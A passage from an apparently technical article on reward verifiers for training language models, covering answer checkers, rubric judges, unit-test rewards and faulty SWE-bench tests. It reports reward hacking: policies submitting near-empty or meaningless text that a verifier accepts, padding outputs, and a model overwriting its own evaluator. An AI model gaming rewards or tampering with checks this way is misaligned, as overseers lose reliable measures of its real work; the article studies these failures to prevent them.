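| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 92 |
| Math-Verify | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 93 |

Rules rarely accept a wrong answer, and about 99% or more of the answers they accepted here were right. In the training framework verl, the checker mostly compares strings, and it accepted 86% of right answers on average. The paper's introduction gives that figure for rules in general, but the other two checkers also parse LaTeX and reject only about half as many right answers.

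The three verifiers reject a larger share of right answers as models improve, because stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers. The share is also larger outside mathematics. On WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset that includes physics and finance, the verifiers accepted only 35% to 58% of right answers.

### How a model-based verifier works

A model-based verifier usually receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between giving the verifier only the extracted answer, such as the contents of the last box, and giving it the policy's whole output. The whole output helps when the extractor would miss the answer, but it is long (4,553 tokens on average in the benchmark) and often contains results that the policy later abandoned. Some teams also leave out the question, as Huang and colleagues did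 for verifiers without special training, to stop them from overthinking the comparison.

A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before its verdict, so it can first convert 45° into radians, for example. A discriminative verifier, or classifier, gives its verdict immediately. Classifiers tend to be stricter. When Li and colleagues gave verifiers whole outputs to mathematics problems and allowed only eight tokens for the verdict, a classifier called xVerify-9B-C judged 83% of outputs correctly but accepted only 54% of correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, judged 78% correctly and accepted 92% of correct answers. Models trained to reason at length produced no valid verdict within eight tokens.

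Many teams use a hybrid of rules and a model. As with TinyV, the model checks only the outputs that the rules reject, so it can't overturn a correct acceptance and has fewer outputs to check. The table shows the effect on the DeepScaleR outputs when the verifier model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model.

| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
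| --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Verify | 93.5% | 99.5% |
| Small model alone | 77.4% | 97.9% |
| Hybrid | 96.8% | 98.6% |

On its own, the small model does worse than the rules, because its reasoning sometimes leads it to reject an obvious match. When it rechecks the answers that the rules rejected, it halves the number of false negatives, but only 70% of the answers it accepted in this step were right. These answers are a small part of the total, so the hybrid's overall precision stays high. This holds only while the policy keeps writing answers like those in the test.

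### Training with a hybrid

Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, once with Math-Verify as the reward and once with the hybrid. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 41.0 before training, 55.0 after training with Math-Verify and 57.3 after training with the hybrid. The hybrid's advantage over Math-Verify came mostly from AIME 2024 (20.4 versus 15.3) and Minerva Math (41.2 versus 37.5). On OlympiadBench, the difference was 0.3 points. Using the hybrid increased training time by about 26%.

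The evaluation script was based on Qwen's rule-based code, so the hybrid reward was more lenient than the benchmark scoring, yet training with it still led to higher benchmark scores. This is more encouraging than the earlier results with TinyV, where scores on strictly graded benchmarks hardly changed. However, each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a single run, and a second run might narrow the 2.3-point gap.

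### A more accurate verifier that failed

To improve the model in the hybrid, the team fine-tuned the small DeepSeek model on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. Among the answers that rules reject, the fine-tuned verifier accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

In training, the fine-tuned verifier did worse than the original. To estimate the true reward, the team drew 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers. The two rewards stayed close for about 450 steps. Then the verifier's reward jumped, while GPT-4o's fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to submit near-empty or meaningless text that the verifier accepted.

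The same thing happened on two other training sets, after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on WebInstruct-Verified. The table compares these runs with others that used either rules alone or a hybrid with general-verifier, a fine-tuned model from another team. The first two rows give the average over the six mathematics benchmarks, and the last row gives the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

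| Training set | Rules | With general-verifier | With the team's fine-tuned verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

These scores again come from the best checkpoints. A team that kept the last checkpoint would have had a much worse model. On WebInstruct-Verified, even the best checkpoint scored slightly below the untrained model's 36.4.

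Huang and colleagues conclude that a verifier's accuracy on fixed data does not reliably predict how it will behave in training. This holds for their own verifier, but general-verifier was both more accurate on fixed data and better in training. Like theirs, it is a fine-tuned model that writes out its reasoning, so neither trait is enough to cause a collapse.

The team also tested the verifiers directly by submitting bad answers to 471 problems. The table shows how often some of the verifiers accepted two kinds of bad answers.

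| Verifier | Near-empty text | Meaningless text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 29.5% | 10.6% |
| general-verifier | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 5.1% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia, a classifier | 0.2% | 0.0% |

These rates don't explain which runs failed. The original DeepSeek model accepted more than a fifth of both kinds of text, yet the policy never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to find it, which is plausible because a policy can't learn from an output it never writes.

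Such an exploit should start on the hardest questions. A worthless text that the verifier accepts 30% of the time gets an average reward of 0.3. That is less than the policy would get by answering a question it gets right 60% of the time, but more than it would get by answering one it never gets right. GRPO also gives an especially large advantage to the only accepted output in a group. The exploit can spread to easier questions if the policy finds particular texts that the verifier accepts nearly every time. Average rates like those in the table would not reveal such texts.

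When the team used the classifier xVerify-3B-Ia in the hybrid, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. The policy scored 21.7 on AIME 2024 at step 550, slightly above the earlier hybrid's 20.4. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend classifiers, arguing that they write out no reasoning for bad text to steer towards acceptance. But this was one run, and Qwen2.5-72B resisted the two kinds of text about as well while writing out its reasoning. A large general judge might be just as safe, though running it millions of times would take more compute.

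### Combining rules with a graded score

All these verifiers output only yes or no, so GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every output fails. A reward model, which scores outputs on a continuous scale, can rank the failures, but it makes too many mistakes to be used alone. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) tested the reward model AceMath-7B-RM on 750 answers to problems that are hard to check. With a low threshold, it accepted 92% of right answers but also 46% of wrong ones. The best set of rules accepted 68% of right answers and no wrong ones.

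Their method, HERO, lets the rules decide which outputs are better and uses the reward model only to rank outputs with the same verdict. Within each group, it rescales the reward model's scores for the rejected outputs so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and does the same separately for the accepted ones. If s is the rescaled score, the reward is

−α + 2αs for a rejected output, and (1 − β) + 2βs for an accepted one.

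With α and β both at 0.05, rejected outputs receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted outputs receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, so the reward model can never raise a rejected output's reward above an accepted one's.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of 2,000 problems. One set had answers that were easy to check by rules, one had answers that were hard to check, and one was an even mix. Each cell gives the average score on four benchmarks with easy-to-check answers, then the average on two with hard-to-check answers.

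| Training problems | Reward model alone | Rules alone | HERO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO did best in every setting. Its largest lead was on the two benchmarks with hard-to-check answers. GPT-4o graded those, so part of that lead could reflect preferences that GPT-4o and the reward model share. Rules graded the other four benchmarks, so this concern doesn't apply to HERO's 3.7-point lead over rules there. On a weaker base model, OctoThinker-8B, HERO's leads over rules after training on easily checked problems were smaller, at 2.5 and 2.3 points.

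Reinforcement learning on hard-to-check problems, with rules alone as the reward, lowered the model's score on the easily checked benchmarks from 48.2 to 47.4. HERO's best result on hard-to-check answers came from training on easily checked problems. A team may so gain more by choosing training problems that its rules can check than by building a verifier for the rest.

The small range of 0.05 doesn't limit the reward model's influence when all outputs in a group have the same verdict and the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO normally does. The division cancels out the range, as it did with a small format weight earlier, so the reward model controls a full-sized update. This seems to have helped when all the outputs were wrong. On HardVerify-Math, ranking only the rejected outputs raised the score from 62.2 to 68.4, and ranking only the accepted ones raised it to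 65.2. When all the outputs are right, though, the benchmark scores them equally, and only the reward model's scores determine the update.

HERO also multiplies all rewards for a question by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. Dividing by the standard deviation would cancel this factor too. Tao and colleagues report gains of 1.2 and 3.8 points for this factor, so either their trainer omits the division or the gains come from variation between runs.

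### Scoring by rubric

Some benchmarks have no reference answer at all. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, comes with a rubric for each conversation, which is a list of criteria with positive or negative weights. A language model, the judge, decides whether the response meets each criterion. The score is

(sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights).

Suppose someone describes chest pain. The rubric gives 10 points for advising emergency care and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and subtracts 8 for recommending a specific drug without a warning. A response that advises emergency care but also recommends the drug without a warning scores (10 − 8) / 15 ≈ 0.13. If the judge misses the drug recommendation, the score is 10 / 15 ≈ 0.67. If the judge catches it but credits a question about symptoms that the response didn't ask, the score is (10 + 5 −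 8) / 15 ≈ 0.47. Errors on heavily weighted criteria distort the reward most, which a count of the judge's errors doesn't show.

The formula works as a reward unchanged. It also gives partial credit, so fewer groups have tied rewards. But a training rubric can have different criteria from a benchmark's rubric, and the judges can differ too.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to search the web and write long reports with citations. For each training question, a language model writes a rubric after a web search. During training, it adds criteria by comparing the agent's latest reports. GPT-4.1-mini scores each report on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score on four benchmarks, including HealthBench, from 53.9 to 65.6.

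The team found that a higher training reward did not necessarily mean higher benchmark scores. A difference between the judges could be one reason. Another may be that the scoring criteria change during training. After each step, the method drops any criterion on which all the reports score the same and keeps those that separate the reports best. Once every report meets a criterion, it no longer adds to the reward, so a policy can improve while its reward stays flat. The reward also dropped when the team ran out of credits for its search service, yet the model was clearly better at step 1,900 than at step 1,000, just before the credits ran out.

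Other experiments in the same study indicate that the choice of judge had a fairly small effect. Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model they had trained the agent from. After 1,000 steps, the average was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. The content of the rubric had larger effects on individual benchmarks. The next table compares short runs that used three kinds of fixed rubric.

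| Rubric | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 |
| Written without a search | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 |
| Written after a search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 |

All three rubrics raised the score on ScholarQA, a benchmark of scientific literature questions, by 7 to 10 points, while scores on the other benchmarks mostly fell or stayed level. The subject matter explains part of this pattern, because the training questions came from OpenScholar, a collection of scientific questions. The policy improved mainly at what its training questions and rubrics covered.

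### Is a cheap judge good enough?

A rubric with a dozen criteria makes a judge expensive, because training needs a verdict on every criterion for every output. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested how much quality is lost by using a cheaper judge. Three of them had earlier run the experiments with inverted test results. For this paper, the team trained Qwen3 models on HealthBench and on PRBench, a similar benchmark for law and finance, with up to twelve judges. Three expensive models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then graded the trained models on separate questions.

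Grading 1,000 HealthBench responses costs about $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, an open model. At those rates, grading a training run of 96,000 responses would cost about $12,800 with Claude and $43 with Gemma. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored on average 0.01 below the best policy in each comparison, on a scale where a perfect response gets 1. Policies trained with the cheapest judges that met an accuracy requirement scored 0.027 below the best on average. On the full HealthBench test, they scored 0.062 below the best and achieved less than half of the improvement available from training.

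A judge's agreement with the expensive models only roughly predicted the result, as the table shows for four judges of Qwen3 8B on the harder part of HealthBench. Agreement is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policy after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | about 0.76 | worse than untrained |
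| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | weak, but better than untrained |

The second and third judges agreed equally well with the expensive models, but one produced a strong policy while the other led to collapse. In the collapsed run, the judge and the policy used the same model. Self-judging doesn't always cause collapse, since Qwen3-8B worked as a judge for *DR Tulu*. That may be partly because *DR Tulu*'s rubrics changed during training and could penalize tricks the policy had started to use. Neither study isolates the cause of its result.

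The title's claim is broader than this evidence. Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results, so the same choice may not work for a new task. They didn't repeat runs with different seeds or test specifically for reward hacking. They noticed that response length drifted during training, which could be harmless or a sign of padding.

In another 2026 study, Moya and colleagues trained a small model to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. The prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying it satisfied the verifier. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% of all outputs were fully correct.

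This experiment made hacking as easy as possible, because the prompt supplied the wrong answer and the model had seen examples of copying it before reinforcement learning. A simpler simulation varied how common hacking was at the start. When 10% of accepted outputs were initially wrong, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

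Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, used a more natural task, in which a model had to explain why an access-control policy allows or blocks a request by naming the features of the request that mattered. A program can compute exactly which features matter by checking all 124,416 possible requests. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against several imperfect verifiers and tracked the exact score separately.

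One verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. The policy learned to satisfy it by naming nearly every feature. In one late example, it named eight features when three would have been enough. Its verifier score ended at 0.940, but its exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the exact score to 0.871. A second verifier rewarded naming the relevant features but didn't penalize extra ones. The policy trained with it ended with a verifier score of 0.974 and an exact score of 0.692.

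A third verifier checked only the decision, which the policy always got right, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal. But when a language model read the explanations and picked out the named features, its errors did no harm.

These results conflict less than the titles suggest. In the runs where correctness fell, the verifier never detected one easy exploit, such as copying a hint or naming extra features. Gemma's errors on HealthBench were presumably more scattered, and a rubric with negative weights can penalize some kinds of padding. The scores from three independent judges rule out large-scale hacking in the successful runs, unless all three miss the same exploits that Gemma misses.

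Arunkumar and colleagues propose measuring a verifier's blind spot before training. They write pairs of texts whose true quality they know and count how often the verifier prefers the worse one. The verifier that checks whether the features are enough preferred the worse text in 21% of pairs, and the one that ignores extra features did so in 13%. A verifier that misread 15% of the features at random had a similar rate, 14%, but its errors only weakened the learning. A team therefore also needs to know whether the verifier errs by scoring too high, and whether the policy can easily produce the texts that the verifier overrates.

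The short training runs are another reason for caution. Plesner and colleagues graded about 96,000 responses in each run. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the policy broke the fine-tuned verifier after about 450 steps of 8,192 outputs each, or roughly 3.7 million outputs. If they had stopped after 96,000 outputs, about 12 steps, their verifier would also have looked good enough.

### Training on the benchmark's own judge

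A team that wants a high HealthBench score could use the benchmark's judge, prompt and scoring formula as its reward. This would remove any mismatch between the reward and the scoring rule, but it might not produce a better model.

Copying a benchmark's rule-based checker as the reward is fairly safe, because nearly every answer it accepts is right. Copying a language-model judge is riskier, because the policy can learn to trigger its false positives. If a benchmark had used the fine-tuned verifier from the experiment by Huang and colleagues as its judge, the run that collapsed would have reached its highest benchmark score just as its answers became meaningless. Because the reward and the score would have matched perfectly, only another grader, such as GPT-4o in that study, would have revealed the problem.

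None of these studies compares a policy trained on the benchmark's own judge with one trained on a different judge. Because of the cost, Plesner and colleagues didn't train with any of their three evaluation judges. They cite a study from the same year, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, as showing that trained policies can exploit a judge's biases.

Indirect evidence suggests that training with the benchmark's own judge would improve scores little. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-8B lowered *DR Tulu*'s score by 1.3 points, and the best cheap judge came within about one point of the best judge tested. Using the same judge for training and evaluation would also mean that the evaluation is no longer an independent check. It therefore seems better to match the benchmark's criteria but train with a different judge, ideally from another company,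 since related models may share biases.

A team can also compare the two judges during training on a sample of outputs, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. If the training reward keeps rising while the other judge's scores level off or fall, someone should read the outputs. Such checks can also be used to correct training. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of accepted outputs against their true labels and used the errors they found to adjust the updates. Correctness reached 95.2%, compared with 2.2% without this correction and 97.2% when they checked every accepted output. A program supplied the true labels in that task, but for medical advice they would have to come from doctors.

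## Unit tests as reward and as benchmark

A medical answer needs a judge because no program can check its quality. Code can also take many acceptable forms, but a checker can run it. Code benchmarks therefore include unit tests, which run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A program normally scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

SWE-bench applies this rule to real software. Each problem pairs a bug report or request from GitHub with the code changes that resolved it. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model sees the report and the old code but not the tests. Its changes must pass every test. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass both before and after, and check that the changes break nothing else.

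Training can use the same rule. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites DeepSWE, which used verified task completion as its only reward. But full success is rare on hard problems, and running a large project's tests takes a lot of compute, so many teams use a reward that is easier to earn or takes less compute to calculate.

### Nine tests out of ten

Suppose a task asks for the largest number in a list and has ten tests. One program keeps track of the largest number so far, starting from zero. It works unless every number in the list is negative, as in one of the tests. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the program earns 0.9 in training, but it scores 0 on a benchmark that requires passing every test.

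The table shows a GRPO group of eight programs, with one correct program, four that start from zero, and three that crash.

| Program | Tests passed | Benchmark score | Advantage, share of tests | Advantage, all tests required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 10 | 1 | +0.95 | +2.65 |
| Starts from zero | 9 | 0 | +0.73 | −0.38 |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | −1.29 | −0.38 |

With partial credit, training reinforces each flawed program about three quarters as strongly as the correct one, instead of discouraging it. Partial credit helps when a group has no correct program, because training still favors programs that nearly work over those that crash.

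A pass-rate reward is only useful if passing more tests means being closer to a correct program. A program can crash because of one misspelled name but otherwise be correct. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that passes most tests but is far from correct. The task is to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. The program multiplies all the numbers together and divides by each one in turn. It passes 84% of the tests before the huge products make it run out of time, and fixing it would take a different algorithm.

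Some rewards give credit even earlier, before any test passes. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a Python program gets 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. A policy that always prints a wrong answer therefore averages 0.6. So does a policy that solves half the problems and crashes on the rest, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The benchmark would give the first policy 0% and the second 50%.

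### Does partial credit raise the score?

Li and colleagues trained three models on programming problems for 768 steps, with 16 programs per problem, and changed only the reward. They also tried RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, averaged over two benchmarks.

| Model and method | One attempt: all tests required | One attempt: share of tests | Any of 16 attempts: all tests required | Any of 16 attempts: share of tests |
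| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| The same model, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit sped up early learning for the first model under GRPO, but the strict reward caught up. With one attempt, the two rewards score within half a point of each other except on Qwen3-4B, where the strict reward does better. With 16 attempts, the strict reward is ahead by about two points in every comparison. Switching from partial credit to the strict reward after 256 steps made little difference.

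To find out why, Li and colleagues took 392 problems for which the policy had produced no correct program and used a stronger model to find one for each. They then made a small update using the partial-credit rewards, which on average barely increased the policy's probability of producing the correct program. They also had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failed programs into those that needed a small repair and those with the wrong approach. In 57% of the groups, at least one program with the wrong approach had a positive advantage while a repairable one had a negative advantage. The sorting depends on one model's judgment, but its result is consistent with that of the update test.

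By contrast, *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports a higher score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward (61.0) than with the strict reward (59.2). This 1.8-point gain is about as large as Qwen3-4B's loss in the other study, so it is weak evidence that rewarding the share of tests passed is better in general.

In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) blame the equal weight that partial credit gives each test. Most tests are easy, so passing a hard one adds very little to the reward. On 53% of the problems in their dataset, more than 90% of the tests were each passed by over 80% of the programs Qwen3-8B wrote before training. Their method, VeRPO, divides each test's weight by roughly the number of tests of similar difficulty. With nine equally easy tests and one hard one, the easy tests together count as much as the hard one, so a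 program that fails only the hard test gets half the maximum reward instead of 0.9 of it. VeRPO also gives extra weight to hard tests and adds a separate reward for passing every test.

They let the model make up to four attempts at each problem, with test feedback after each.

| Reward | BigCodeBench-Hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tests required, GRPO | 43.3 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
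| Share of tests only | 43.5 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| VeRPO without partial credit | 44.3 | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| VeRPO with plain share of tests | 44.3 | 32.0 | 35.8 |
| VeRPO | 45.7 | 33.1 | 40.4 |

VeRPO's headline gain is 8.8 points on Codeforces, a set of hard competition problems. About three of those points come from changes other than partial credit, such as a bonus for succeeding in fewer attempts, since they remain when partial credit is removed. Reweighted partial credit adds the other 5.8 points, while plain partial credit adds only about one. With a single attempt per problem, as in the study by Li and colleagues, VeRPO's average gain over GRPO was just 1.3 points. Partial credit seems worth trying when the model can revise its program, provided the strict reward is kept too.

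### Similarity to a known patch

Software projects are much harder to run than competition programs, because each needs its own environment. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, avoided running any code. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on GitHub bug reports and compared its patch with the one that the project had accepted. A badly formatted output gets −1. Otherwise the reward is a text similarity from Python's standard library,

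2 × (matching characters) / (total characters in both patches).

This reward can be higher for a wrong patch than for a right one. Suppose the accepted patch is the single line `if n > 0:`, which has nine characters. The line `if n < 0:` reverses the condition but matches eight of them, so it gets 16/18 ≈ 0.89. If n is a whole number, `if n >= 1:` is equivalent to the accepted line, but it gets 16/19 ≈ 0.84. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage equivalent solutions.

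The trained model still solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that engineers screened for OpenAI. For that figure, the model wrote 500 patches per problem, and the team's software chose one using tests the model had also written. In a simpler comparison, each model received the files that needed changing and wrote one patch.

| Model | Correct format | Problems solved |
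| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| After imitating example solutions | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Format explains much here too. Among well-formatted patches, 44% of the untrained model's were correct, compared with 36% of the final model's, though the untrained model may have managed the format mainly on easy problems. The final model's five-point lead over the model trained by imitation is better evidence that it learned something about fixing bugs from the reward, since both models had learned the format.

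Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding only exact copies of the accepted patch. The average reward grew more slowly and was still about zero at the end of training, and the model ended up worse at repairs than with the similarity reward. Partial credit clearly helped here, because real patches vary so much that the model almost never earns the strict reward. *Satori-SWE* (2025) had less success with text matching, which reduced syntax errors but didn't improve the model's reasoning. Text similarity is probably best kept for projects whose tests a team can't run.

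### When the reward's tests are too weak

Even when a reward requires every test to pass, wrong code can receive it if the tests miss a bug. Unlike the random errors discussed earlier, this false positive recurs every time the model writes the same program.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured what this does to training. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them. The study used MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 generated tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and five used only the extra ones. Zhang then used the extra tests to score all the models on 292 held-out tasks.

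The runs with the original tests collected 8.37 points more training reward than the other runs, but scored only 0.20 points lower on the new tasks. The 8.37 points are a difference between the two sets of runs, not a rise during training. The original tests are weaker, so they accept more programs. Among the programs they rewarded, the share that failed the extra tests hardly changed, going from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

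Zhang decided beforehand that a loss of less than 1.5 points would be acceptable, and the upper confidence limit on the loss was 0.75 points. This is reassuring, but training raised scores on the new tasks by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 0.75 would be roughly a third of the gain.

A check that needs little compute predicted, before training, which tasks would most often give false rewards. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false rewards in training. On the 77 tasks that the check flagged, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the other 173. Repairing the tests of 18 tasks would remove about half of the false rewards.

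The extra tests can be wrong too. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed the extra tests, and confirmed that 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. Earlier versions of the examination put the share of wrong programs at 69% and then 60%, so the figure depends a lot on how carefully someone examines the programs.

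Training did not seem to introduce the bugs. Zhang looked at 11 recurring wrong outputs and sampled the untrained models again. Among programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, 9 of the 11 wrong outputs were at least as common before training as after. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but two other small models showed similar patterns, and doubling the training to 800 steps did not increase false rewards.

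This is much milder than the collapse that Egashira and colleagues caused with a keyword, probably because a keyword works on every question, while a gap in one task's tests helps only on that task. GRPO also gives a correct program and a wrong one the same reward if both pass, so it doesn't favor the wrong one. If a group has no correct program, the only programs GRPO can reinforce are wrong ones. In Zhang's main runs, this happened in 12% of the groups in which any program passed.

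Tests that the policy can change are far more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated it. By the end, it did so in 99.9% of its outputs and solved 1.2% of the problems. A team should at least keep the tests and the evaluator out of the policy's reach.

Weak tests are easy to repair badly. Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model rejected the known correct patch. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) requires the known patch to keep passing, and allows a new check only if it follows from the problem description or the software's established public behavior. Its team repaired 4,909 of 5,351 weak test suites under these rules. In paired training runs on the same tasks, the run with the original tests had retired 40.9% of the tasks as mastered by step 250, compared with 29.0%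 for the run with the repaired tests. Apparently, the model still couldn't do some of the tasks retired under the weak tests.

### When the benchmark's own tests are wrong

OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention. The rest of the 82 had other faults.

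One problem is to make a tool in the pylint project read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails. Another problem comes from a patch that resolved three issues in the SymPy library, and its tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. But the 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Models may also pass faulty problems by recalling details that the problem doesn't give. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. The tests for one of them needed an unmentioned parameter called `edit_only`, which the model recalled in its reasoning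 from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

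Some of these tasks also have tests that are too weak. Human reviewers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. Excluding the tasks that the agents judged broken leaves 531, so the models must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the human reviewers' count. Some of those passes may be correct solutions that happened to fit the tests, but others could be incomplete fixes or rely on memorized details.

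OpenAI didn't train models on these tests, but using them as a reward could penalize correct patches. Suppose eight patches all solve the pylint problem, but only one happens to use the function name the tests require, `get_annotation`. That patch gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. Training then favors guessing or remembering what the project's developers wrote. If none of the eight patches uses that name, the model learns nothing from the group. Tests for features the user didn't request would also reward patches for adding them, and weak tests would reward incomplete patches.

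Matching the reward exactly to the benchmark's scoring rule can still raise the score, especially if the model has memorized the projects, but it would be a poor way to improve the model's programming. Many training tasks also come from GitHub patches and their tests, so they are likely to have similar faults. It is sensible to start by checking the tasks that a strong model almost never solves, as long as someone also checks for weak tests among those it always solves.

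### Queries that return the right rows by chance

In text-to-SQL, a model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Execution match works like a test suite with only one test. It runs the model's query and a reference query on the same database and accepts the answer if they return the same result.

Suppose a table lists four employees. Ana and Ben work in sales and earn $62,000 and $48,000. Chloe and David work in the legal department and earn $71,000 and $45,000. The question is who earns the most in the legal department. The reference query keeps only the legal department's employees, sorts them by salary from high to low, and returns the first name, Chloe. A query that omits the department filter also returns Chloe, because she earns the most in the whole company.

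Two kinds of partial reward are easy to compute. One is the F1 score of the returned rows, which falls when the query returns wrong rows or omits correct ones. The other gives the model's query a fifth of a point for each of the reference query's five parts it contains. The last column adds a second database, in which Ana earns $80,000.

| Model's query | Execution match | Row F1 | Shared parts | Match on both databases |
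| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, but finds the maximum without sorting | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Forgets the department | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sorts from low to high | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Returns every employee | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

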